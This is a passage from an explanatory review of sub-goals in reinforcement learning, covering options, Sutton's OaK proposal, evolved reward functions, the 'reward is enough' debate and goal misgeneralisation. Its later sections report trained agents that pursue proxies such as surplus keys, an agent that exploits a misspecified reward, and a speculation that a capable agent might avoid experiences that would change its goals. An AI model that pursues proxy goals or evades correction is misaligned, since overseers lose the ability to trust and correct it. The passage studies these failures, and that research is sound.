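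On ten Atari games that require difficult exploration or have long delays before rewards, Wayfarer achieved the best results of any agent trained on a single stream of experience. The largest gains came in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross many dangerous rooms to find a few rewards. Options that the agent discovered in one part of a game also worked in parts it had never seen, which is evidence of reuse. But although each option has its own target and behaviour, it has no completion condition and stops with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what it has achieved.

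Options may generalise better if their sub-goals specify only the relevant features of a situation. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) argue that most methods require the agent to reproduce an entire situation, so each option applies only in a small region and the number of options soon becomes unmanageable. Their method selects a few relevant features for each sub-goal. For example, an option for getting a key should not also require an enemy to be in a particular place. Agents using this method explored quickly in three image-based tasks with rare rewards, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. This supports Sutton and colleagues' decision to define subtasks by features rather than whole situations.

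Wayfarer's options ignore the game's reward, however, while Sutton and colleagues' depend on it, because the two serve different purposes. An agent that has never found a reward can't use reward to decide where to go, so it needs some other reason to leave familiar territory. Once it knows where the rewards and penalties are, ignoring them produces options like the one that takes the agent through the field.

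### Does hierarchy help only because it improves exploration?

An agent that chooses single actions at random tends to stay near where it started because many of its moves cancel out, while one that follows an option for 20 steps can cross a room. Hierarchy might therefore help mainly by taking the agent to places it would otherwise miss. If so, better exploration could replace hierarchy.

Liu and Jing's results support this explanation for option-critic, since a single option with enough exploration did better than eight options without it. However, their task was small enough for one policy to learn completely, and exploring within an option is a different problem from finding a distant reward. Lintunen and Machado attribute Wayfarer's gains to a combination of exploration, faster credit assignment and generalisation. Their agent appears to favour options at the edge of the area it has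 explored and to use single actions once a region becomes familiar. It learns the single actions by replaying experience that the options produced, so the options can become less important as the agent improves. Similarly, the robots in Zhou and Kao's experiments could act without the hierarchy that helped to train them.

But exploration can't explain every gain. Splitting the policy into two levels also helped robots that learned from fixed recordings and so could not explore. In Sutton and colleagues' gridworlds, the planner already had models of the whole grid, and options helped because a single update could carry value across many squares. An agent may need options to explore early on and still benefit later from the shorter chains of decisions they create.

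### OaK and higher levels of abstraction

Sutton's OaK proposal, short for "options and knowledge", would let an agent create its own subtasks throughout its life. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, the agent would continually repeat five steps. For the forager, they might work as follows:

1. Feature construction: the agent combines existing features into a new one, such as "stick in hand".
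2. Subtask: it sets itself the problem of reaching a situation where that feature is high, while still counting the original reward.
3. Option: it learns a way of getting a stick and a rule for when to stop.
4. Model: it learns how long getting a stick usually takes, what it costs and what the situation will be afterwards.
5. Planning: it uses the model to compare getting a stick with its other choices, without considering every footstep.

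Repeating the process would produce higher levels. Once the forager can get a stick in one decision, it can learn options such as "dig up a root" and "stock the camp", which may each use features and models from earlier rounds. Sutton and colleagues suggest that an agent could also use planning to build a long option's model from the models of shorter ones. They also want results from later steps to influence earlier ones, so that the agent keeps making the kinds of features that have proved useful in planning.

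The forager's critic only assigned a value to the stick, but OaK would make getting the stick a separate problem with its own solution. If the stick later became useful against leopards, the agent could reuse the option and the model, and would only need to update its estimate of the value of having a stick.

The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton named two unsolved requirements. One is reliable continual learning, because neural networks that keep training can forget what they learned earlier or lose the ability to learn new things. The other is generating new features from existing ones. Sutton said he could not show large-scale examples mainly because the field did not yet have what OaK needs.

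Sutton described possible solutions in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. To prevent forgetting, the agent would learn a separate step size for each weight in the network. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new experience would change only a few weights by much. To find new features, a method called continual backprop keeps adding units with random weights to the network, and ordinary training then shows which are useful. This would supply candidate features, but it has not yet produced the layers of subtasks that OaK requires.

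In the same interview, Sutton said the field had no examples of an agent learning a model and then planning with it, though he expected that someone might find a counterexample. MuZero is one, because it searches for good moves with a model it has learned. Sutton's former student Khurram Javed made a narrower claim, that nobody has done this with abstractions the agent discovered for itself. MuZero doesn't contradict that claim, because it plans in single moves.

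Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to pursue these ideas. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) describes the lab's first research post, which introduced a learning method called NetworkIDBD. Standard training attributes an error to all of a network's weights, so the network also learns from noise. NetworkIDBD gives more credit to signals that reliably predict something, and in the lab's tests it learned a real pattern that standard training did not learn. This could help with continual learning, but the result does not involve options or show an agent creating a hierarchy.

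Another objection is that Sutton argues against building structure into agents when they could learn it, yet OaK has a great deal of built-in structure. The researcher Jake Beck pointed this out on the podcast TalkRL and suggested that an agent could learn the learning procedure itself. Sutton holds that an agent's design should contain nothing specific to its world, and the five steps meet that condition because they do not mention sticks, hallways or any other particular thing. Even so, the agent would discover only which sub-goals to have, because its designers would already have decided that valued features should become sub-goals.

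## Evolved rewards: sub-goals set by an outer search

OaK would turn features that a value function already rates highly into separate sub-goals. A sub-goal can also come from the reward itself, if a slower process put it there before the agent starts learning. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes taste as a stand-in for natural selection, because an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. The animal doesn't have to learn this by predicting a later reward.

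Singh and colleagues simulated such a process. They used a computer search in place of evolution and looked at which rewards it favoured.

### Two boxes and a reward for opening them

The agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two of the four corners hold a box, and the boxes stay there for the agent's whole life. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat on that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Eating satisfies the agent's hunger for one step.

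The agent's fitness is the number of times it eats in its life, but it learns from a separate reward. It uses Q-learning, a form of TD learning that keeps a value for each action in each situation, with a discount factor of 0.99.

A reward function here gives a number between −1 and 1 to each of seven combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. It ignores where the agent is. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 such functions and compared the average fitness of agents that learned from them in 200 sampled environments. They were looking for the optimal reward function, which they define as

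r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime spent learning from reward r, F is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and chance. Some of the candidate reward functions rewarded only eating, so the best candidate could not do worse than those. The experiment tested whether it would do better, and what it would reward besides eating.

In the first of two conditions, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the second, they lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the last 10,000. For each condition, the table lists the best reward function overall and the best one that distinguished only between eating and not eating.

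| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: eating only | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: eating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
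| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Both of the best reward functions favour opening a box, although this adds nothing to fitness by itself. In the second condition, every reward for a hungry agent is negative, but adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best behaviour in this task. A hungry agent gets −0.01 for a half-open box and −0.05 on other steps, so the difference works like a bonus of 0.04 for opening a box.

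The small penalties for hunger also encourage the agent to explore. All values start near zero, so an action that the agent has tried and been slightly penalized for looks worse than one it hasn't tried. Reward functions that gave a hungry agent exactly 0 and rewarded only eating did far worse.

Agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. This works because an open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the trip between boxes usually takes fewer. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited near one box. Some other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

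### Practising before there is any food

In the second condition, an agent cannot eat during the first 10,000 steps. If its reward depends only on eating, every step gives −0.01 whatever it does, and the value of every action approaches

−0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1

Value learning then has nothing to pass back, because going to a box is worth no more than walking into a wall. With the better reward, an agent that never opens a box expects a return of −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5, while one that opens a box now and every ten steps afterwards expects about −4.58. That difference is enough for the agent to learn where the boxes are and how to open them.

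*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), the first report of the experiment, states that the agents that had practised ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Those rewarded only for eating ate slowly at first and sped up as they learned that opening boxes led to food.

A potential-based bonus could not have replaced the built-in reward, because it only changes the agent's starting values, and the agent would have had 10,000 steps without food to unlearn them. Experience cannot change the built-in reward for opening boxes, so the agent would keep opening them for life even if food never appeared. Opening boxes is therefore a sub-goal in the fourth sense, unlike the forager's stick, but the agent did not learn this sub-goal.

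### What the search supplies and what learning supplies

Singh and colleagues say the results illustrate how rewards can suit many environments, while the values each agent learns suit only its own. Boxes contain food in every environment, so the search could build in a reward for opening them. The boxes' positions vary, so each agent has to learn its own route by giving value to the squares that lead to a box.

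The division isn't strict, because a built-in reward can help even when value learning could find the sub-goal. In another experiment, which Singh and colleagues reported in 2009, food was in one corner and water in another. Only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. An agent rewarded only for eating could have learned to value water as a step toward food. But every reward function that beat the best eating-only function also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04 per step. Agents with much stronger incentives to avoid thirst drank so often that they ate too little.

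In a further experiment, a reward made up for a fault in the agent. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. Whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird could see a worm only when it was on the same square. The bird planned with a learned model based on the false assumption that its current observation contained everything relevant, so it expected worms where it had found them before.

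When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward function, the bird ate 408.7. That function put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same place. This bird needed to keep exploring all its life, whereas an agent should usually explore less as it learns.

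Singh and colleagues accept that rewarding fitness alone would be enough for an agent with unlimited time, a stable environment and a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue similarly that desires for food and sex have an evolutionary benefit only because people don't fully understand what leads to descendants. On this account, even eating is a sub-goal that evolution built into the reward. It differs from play or exploration only in that it is more directly connected to reproduction.

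The search was expensive, however. Testing 54,000 functions in 200 environments takes 10.8 million lifetimes for each condition, even before trying different learning settings.

### Tuning rewards to winning

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, applied the same idea to a much harder task. Their agents played capture the flag, in which two teams try to carry each other's flags home, in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. A match lasts 4,500 steps, so with their discount factor of 0.99, a reward for winning is discounted at the start to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of its full value. An agent trained only on match results learned nothing.

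The successful agents learned from 13 kinds of events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged by an opponent. Jaderberg and colleagues decided whether each event was good or bad, and an outer search set how much it counted. They trained 30 agents at once. From time to time, an agent that was doing badly against another copied the other agent's network and reward weights, and the program then randomly raised or lowered a few of the copied reward weights by 20%. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximised the internal rewards, while the copying favoured rewards that led to wins.

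These agents won more often than strong human players. In a test without opponents, agents trained with evolved rewards captured 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for otherwise similar agents trained on the game's standard points.

The weights also changed as the agents improved. The reward for picking up the enemy flag was large early in training and smaller later, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for losing a flag doubled. Agents spent more time defending their base as that penalty grew. The usefulness of a sub-goal therefore depends on the agent's skill, as it did for chess pieces. But the designers had supplied all 13 sub-goals and their signs, so the search did not discover them.

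### Learning a reward by gradient

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues used a neural network as the reward function and replaced the exhaustive search with a calculation. The reward changes the agent's policy, and the policy affects how much task reward the agent collects over its life. The researchers could therefore calculate how a small change to the reward network would affect the lifetime total, and adjust the network to raise that total. Following this effect through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so they followed it through only a few and used a learned value function to estimate the rest. This means the outer search also relied on bootstrapping.

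Every new agent started with a random policy, and only the reward network carried over from one lifetime to the next. In one task, the agent had to pick up a key before it could open any of three boxes. The key itself gave no reward, the contents of the boxes varied between lifetimes, and the positions of all the objects changed every episode. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box. Agents trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy, because the reward network had encoded the fact that every box requires the key.

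Zheng and colleagues describe this as knowledge of what to do rather than how to do it. They tested this by swapping the left and right actions and the up and down actions. Policies from earlier lifetimes then did badly, but the learned reward could still train new agents because it depended on what changed in the environment, not on which action the agent chose. It also worked for agents that had extra diagonal moves or used a different learning algorithm. This is a strong form of reuse because a new agent gets the target without the old behaviour. When nothing had changed, however, one of the methods that carried over policies did better because its agents already knew how to move around.

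In these systems, the designer still chooses the final outcome. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, removed that choice in a simulated ecosystem. Each creature inherits its reward weights from its mother, adjusts them based on its own experience, and passes the adjusted weights to its offspring. Selection depends only on whether creatures survive and reproduce, not on a formula that scores success. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that its original rewards had encouraged. A slow process can thus remove a built-in sub-goal as well as create one, though this one was faster than genetic evolution because parents passed on what they had learned.

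### Agents that choose their own goals

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent could choose its own goals during its life. The agent would have two levels. The upper level selects a situation as the goal, and the lower level receives a reward of 1 for reaching it. The upper level needs some standard for choosing, which Gershman calls a subjective function because it depends on the state of the agent and not on an outside task. His main candidate is the expected sum of future TD errors:

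U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V − V̂

V is the return the agent would get by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that return. The sum reduces to this difference for the same reason that the forager's intermediate values cancelled. Suppose the agent has three goals to choose from. The first is worth 0.9, and the agent already predicts 0.9. The second is impossible, and it predicts 0. The third is worth 0.6, but it predicts only 0.2. The scores are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the agent picks the third. Once it has learned to predict that goal's value correctly, the score falls to 0 and it moves on to another goal.

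Choosing a goal here changes the agent's reward, unlike choosing an option, which serves the reward the agent already has. Gershman cites an experiment with four- and five-year-olds as evidence that people choose goals in this way. When adults told the children to fetch a pencil, most took one within easy reach. When invited to make a game of it, they tended to choose pencils they had to jump for. The result shows that children set themselves goals that adults would not, but many theories of play could explain it.

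The agent also knows V̂ but not V, so it would have to predict the errors in its own predictions. Gershman says the proposal is not yet a practical algorithm. The formula also does not favour goals that keep the agent alive. Gershman expects natural selection to remove creatures that enjoy falling off cliffs, so the proposal still relies on an outer search.

### The argument that reward is enough

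*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the most general case for a single reward. It proposes that intelligence and all the abilities associated with it serve to maximise reward.

Silver and colleagues start from the complexity of the world. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and even mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. Keeping hunger low in such a world requires these abilities, so nobody has to specify a separate goal for each. The choice of reward may hardly matter, since even an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might eventually have to understand tides, persuade people to help and build a company. They separately conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment would acquire these abilities in practice, but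 they don't guarantee how quickly.

*Reward Is Not Enough*, a reply by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, objects that the paper doesn't clearly distinguish evolution from learning within a lifetime. If evolution is the process that maximises reward, then reward can obviously produce intelligence, because evolution produced us. If the claim is about learning within a lifetime, Byrnes considers it mostly false for animals, because brains learn from several training signals.

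One of his examples is a young bird learning to sing, whose brain has a built-in way of judging the song. If better singing brings more reward, a bird that sings badly will find practice unrewarding and go foraging, although it needs practice most. Rewarding worse singing would teach the bird to sing badly, and rewarding improvement would lead a bird that improves slowly to give up. According to *Reward Is Not Enough*, which cites research by Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg, birds evolved two reward signals that avoid these problems. The brain area that controls the song gets more reward for singing well, while the area that decides how to spend time gets more reward for practising when the song is poor.

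In principle, a value function could handle this with one signal by crediting practice for the better songs that follow. But those songs come many sessions later and the bird has never sung well, so its critic has little to learn from. The Boxes agent is in much the same position before food appears, and in both cases evolution or a search can help by rewarding practice directly.

Byrnes's other main example is about perception. A camper named Ned hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If this bad experience changed every connection in his brain to make such experiences rarer, Ned might sensibly avoid camping there again, but he might also stop opening his eyes or recognising spiders. Perception therefore has to be trained for accuracy, whether what he perceives is good or bad. The same is true of a critic, which would be useless if training raised its predictions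 instead of making them correct.

### What the defenders can answer

Silver and colleagues briefly distinguish evolution from lifetime learning. They suggest that evolution may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning from an internal reward explains how it becomes an adult brain. They cite the Boxes paper for this and note that the internal reward may differ from the goal it serves. This answers the criticism that they confuse the two processes, but they also concede that the reward an animal learns from may not be the outcome evolution selects for.

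The objection about the number of training signals can be answered by reading *Reward Is Enough* as a claim about what abilities are for, which leaves open how each part of the agent learns. The paper allows an agent to break reward maximisation into parts such as predicting value and learning a model, and says that value functions provide "rich secondary signals" through bootstrapping. On this reading, Ned's eyes can learn to see accurately because accurate vision helps him get reward. Byrnes anticipated and largely accepted this reply in *Reward Is Not Enough*, but he did not think the paper or its title conveyed such a modest claim.

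In these experiments, a single outcome worked much better as a standard for judging whole agents than as the only signal an agent learned from. Counting meals was enough to select a reward for opening boxes, and counting wins was enough to tune 13 internal rewards. But agents rewarded only for eating learned nothing useful about boxes before food appeared, and agents rewarded only for winning never learned to play.

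These failures do not refute the conjecture about powerful agents in rich environments, because the learners were simple and the rewards very sparse. Silver and colleagues write that learning over long periods of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback, which they treat as part of the reward. Their hypothesis therefore depends on a reward that arrives often enough to learn from. Evolution provides such a reward for animals, and a designer or an outer search has to provide it for artificial agents.

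## Keys and chests: sub-goals pursued after they stop being useful

The agents in the box experiment would have kept opening boxes for life, because an outer search had built that preference into their reward. A learned sub-goal isn't built into the reward, so it should fade once it stops leading to reward, as the value of the forager's stick did. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a trained agent that seemed to be an exception. It learned to collect keys because they opened chests, and it kept collecting them when it already had more than it could use.

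### More keys than chests

In a game that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019, the agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by walking over it, which earns no reward. If it has a key when it reaches a chest, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent receives a reward. The rules were the same in training and testing, but the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

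Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, the method also used to train the Crafter agent, for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. In the test mazes, it routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys had no chest to open. Occasionally it headed for the pictures of keys that showed its inventory in the corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. The paper describes these behaviours without reporting how often they occurred.

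Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In new conditions, the agent still acts competently but pursues something other than what its reward measured. Their formal definition requires that the agent's path be easier to explain as the pursuit of some reward than as a set of fixed responses to what it observes, and that the reward it actually collects be low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low. This matters here because an agent that collects every key first can still open every chest and mainly loses time. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, a 100-step detour lowers the discounted value of the last chest by only about 10%.

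### Why another key always predicted reward

A small example shows how a value function could produce this behaviour. Suppose a training maze has two keys and four chests. The number of rewards the agent can still collect is the number of keys left or chests left, whichever is smaller. Opening a chest uses up one of each, so there are always two more chests than keys, and the number of rewards still available always equals the number of keys left. In the table, "keys left" includes those the agent is carrying.

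| | Keys left | Chests left | Rewards still available | Prediction of one reward per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training maze, at the start | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Training maze, after one chest | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Test maze, at the start | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Test maze, after one chest | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If we ignore discounting, a critic that predicts one reward per key is exactly right in every training maze, so it produces no TD errors that would teach it to count chests. The correct rule needs a combined feature, like the forager's "hungry and food", but training in these mazes doesn't push a network to learn that feature.

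With discounting, picking up a key raises the predicted value because the reward is now closer, and this increase reinforces going after keys. Since chests are plentiful in training, the agent can do well by heading for the next key and opening chests along the way. In a maze with many keys and few chests, the same policy collects keys first.

This explanation fits the behaviour, but Langosco and colleagues did not measure the critic's estimates in this game. The policy could have learned to go after every key even if the critic was accurate, because ignoring a key was never better in training.

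### Is the fault in the critic or the policy?

Langosco and colleagues did separate the critic from the policy in another game, CoinRun, where the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and in training the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

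They first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimates, but they were much higher near the end of a level. The critic had therefore learned to value the place where the coin used to be.

They then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back. The critic and the policy had both generalised wrongly, but in different ways, even though they shared most of a neural network.

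This is possible because, as in Crafter, the trained policy acts without the critic. The agent could not go past the wall in any training level, so training did not ensure that the policy's actions there would match the critic's values. Langosco and colleagues conclude that a policy could pursue the wrong thing even if its critic had learned the true values. The values a critic learns in training are therefore an unreliable guide to what the agent will pursue in new conditions.

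Researchers could run a similar test for keys by removing one surplus key from a test maze and checking whether the critic's estimate falls and whether the agent changes its route. If the agent detours for a surplus key that doesn't raise the estimate, the fault is in the policy. If the key does raise the estimate, the critic is wrong too.

### A language model and a key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a weaker attraction to useless keys in a very different agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text map of a small grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

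The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key, but fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and about half of random moves would also lead toward the key. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half for an agent with no preference. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, but this small difference could easily be due to chance.

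Nobody has shown that this habit came from value learning. Arghal and colleagues tested an already trained model and did not examine its training or a critic. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instructions. The prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have drawn attention to the key. The result shows that an agent can pursue a familiar means to a goal without having learned its value from reward in the same task.

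### Has the means become an end?

One interpretation of Langosco and colleagues' experiment is that the agent first sought keys to open chests and later sought them for their own sake. As evidence for this, the agent finds keys in mazes it has never seen, so it isn't repeating a fixed route, and it gives up some discounted reward to reach them. But it also tries to reach the pictures of collected keys in the inventory display, which fits this interpretation less well. An agent that wanted to have keys would gain nothing by chasing ones it already had, so this behaviour looks more like a learned response to the sight of a key.

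On the other reading, the agent is applying a prediction outside the conditions in which it was true, and would stop collecting surplus keys if it kept learning. The experiment can't rule this out, because the agent never trained on mazes with surplus keys. In the forager example, a sub-goal counts as persistent if the agent pursues it for longer than slow learning can explain, but that standard applies only to an agent that is still learning.

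*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) distinguishes intermediate goals that are necessary given the end designers have imposed from those that arise by accident from the way training and later conditions happen to combine. An agent rewarded for opening chests has to seek keys, so collecting the first few is a necessary goal. Collecting surplus keys is an accidental one, since no chest requires them.

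A means can also become an end through the reward function, as when a reward for raw value gave the forager a reason never to eat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an example with three situations. The agent waits in the first, where the reward is 0, until it gets a chance to move on. The second gives a reward of −1 but leads to the third, which gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the first.

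Suppose the large reward is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the first situation at each step. A round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the second situation a reward of 5, a round appears to earn 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the second situation appears to earn 5 per step. An agent that maximises this reward stays there forever and actually loses 1 per step. Marklund and colleagues proved that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if the final reward is large enough and hard enough to reach again.

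The mistake can arise when a program learns a reward function from people's choices. People often choose a step because of where it leads, but the usual method treats the choice as evidence that the step is rewarding in itself. If people compare only single steps, and choose according to immediate reward plus later value, the method learns the value function and uses it as the reward. More training then makes the agent better at pursuing steps that people valued only as means. The keys agent is different because it was never rewarded for keys, so further training in the test mazes would discourage the detours.

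### Training with surplus keys

Adding some unusual levels to training can prevent the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in test levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere at test time.

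In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the keys game. Most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, and the rest had ten keys and three chests. The agent could see every key and chest, and the keys it was carrying. The researchers judged agents by their return in key-rich mazes. Counting surplus keys would have been misleading, because picking up several keys before going to a chest can be efficient.

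With standard training, agents overvalued keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were key-rich. When key-rich mazes are rarer, the mistake lowers the average return too little to be corrected reliably. Suppose that collecting too many keys lowers the return in a key-rich maze from 2.7 to 2.4. If only one maze in 100 is key-rich, the average return falls by 0.003, which other training errors can easily mask. The agent may therefore keep collecting too many keys even after being penalised for it many times.

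Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that choose training mazes according to regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the maze, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In the example, the regret is 0.3 in a key-rich maze and close to 0 elsewhere. A program that selects mazes with high regret will therefore repeat the key-rich ones until the agent improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its return is within the same margin of the best return under any mix of the available mazes.

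In practice, the program has to estimate the best possible return. When the researchers calculated it exactly, their most flexible method worked well even when only one maze in 100,000 was key-rich. When the program used the highest return the agent had achieved in each maze, the same method did worse than standard training. Agents rarely did well in key-rich mazes by luck, so the program underestimated how much they could improve.

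These results support the view that agents collect surplus keys because of a mistaken prediction, since enough contrary evidence in training prevents the behaviour. But these agents met key-rich mazes throughout training, so the results do not show how easily an agent would lose the habit once it had formed.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that we should not expect an agent's aims to match its reward. In Turner's account, reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever led it to the reward. If a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and carrying trash. This can happen without the robot thinking about reward, and the robot may never come to want reward.

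Turner also argues that selecting for agents that get reward need not produce agents that pursue it. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. The same reasoning applies to keys, since every reward in the training mazes required one. Turner limits this argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning. It applies to the keys agent because PPO is one of these methods.

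The essay's commenters disagreed about how far the argument goes. Paul Christiano expects gradient descent to favour reward-seeking in systems that understand the world well, because choosing the actions most likely to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task. Lukas Finnveden finds Turner's view less plausible when the reward and the task always differ slightly, because an agent that reasons about reward can then always do slightly better. Richard Ngo thinks Turner stated the point far too strongly. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

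The keys experiments do not settle this dispute. In the original training mazes, pursuing reward and pursuing keys produced much the same behaviour, so neither had an advantage. Adding mazes with many keys favoured agents that took the number of chests into account, as Christiano's argument predicts. Turner's account predicts the same result, because those mazes did not reinforce collecting every key. Turner's central claim is also about whether agents come to value the reward signal itself, and the keys agent had no way to pursue that signal directly, for example by pressing a button that delivers it.

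Steven Byrnes suggested that a capable agent that wanted to complete its task and understood how it was being trained might avoid experiences that would change what it wanted. Ngo added that an agent with no such intention may still settle on another goal because it has not explored enough. In both cases, the sub-goal could last because the agent never collects the evidence against it. Limited experience explains the keys agent's behaviour well, and the agent shows no sign of deliberately avoiding correction.

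### What continued learning would show

The most informative experiment would be to let the trained agent keep learning in key-rich mazes while recording how many surplus keys it collects and how much each one adds to the critic's estimate. If the agent has only made a wrong prediction, that amount should fall to zero, and the detours should disappear soon afterwards. If the detours continue long after the estimate has been corrected, something other than predicted reward must be maintaining them.

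A slow decline in collecting surplus keys would be weak evidence that keys had become an end in themselves, because collecting them loses the agent little reward and so training only weakly discourages it. With a discount factor of 0.999, a ten-step detour reduces the value of the chest it delays by only 1%. The evidence would be stronger if the agent much more quickly stopped making other mistakes that lose equally little reward.

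The behaviour might even get worse at first. In the example, after the agent has opened one of the two chests in the test maze, three keys are left and the critic predicts three rewards. If the episode ends when the last chest opens, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the TD error is 1 − 3 = −2. Until the critic improves, learning discourages the agent from opening the last chest, even though that is the only useful thing left to do.

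Some agents should also continue training without reward, because other kinds of learning may change what an agent pursues. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without information about reward and then pursued the coin correctly. If the keys agent stopped pursuing surplus keys under the same conditions, corrected reward predictions could not explain the change.

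## Sequence and language models: sub-goals without a bootstrapped value function

An agent can also acquire sub-goals by imitating others that already have them. A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next action in a recording. Knowing where a walker is heading makes the next step easier to predict, so a model trained only to predict the next step may learn to represent destinations. It needs no reward or value function to do this.

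Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They then used what the model had learned to solve long tasks with a single reward at the end.

### Inferring where other agents are going

In the simpler of the two environments, an agent moves around a 7-by-7 grid with four walls and eight coloured squares. Each task is a list of colours to visit in order. The episode ends if the agent steps on the wrong colour or takes more than 100 steps. In the other, the agent controls a simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, by setting the force at each of its eight joints. The ant walks between four colours, and an episode lasts up to 500 steps.

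The grid's colours come in four fixed pairs, and each pair counts as one sub-goal. The training recordings covered 16 tasks with three sub-goals each and contained observations and actions but no rewards or labels. The test task had six sub-goals, and none of its five transitions between sub-goals appeared in the training tasks. The ant trained on lists of three colours and was tested on a list of four, again with only transitions that were absent from training.

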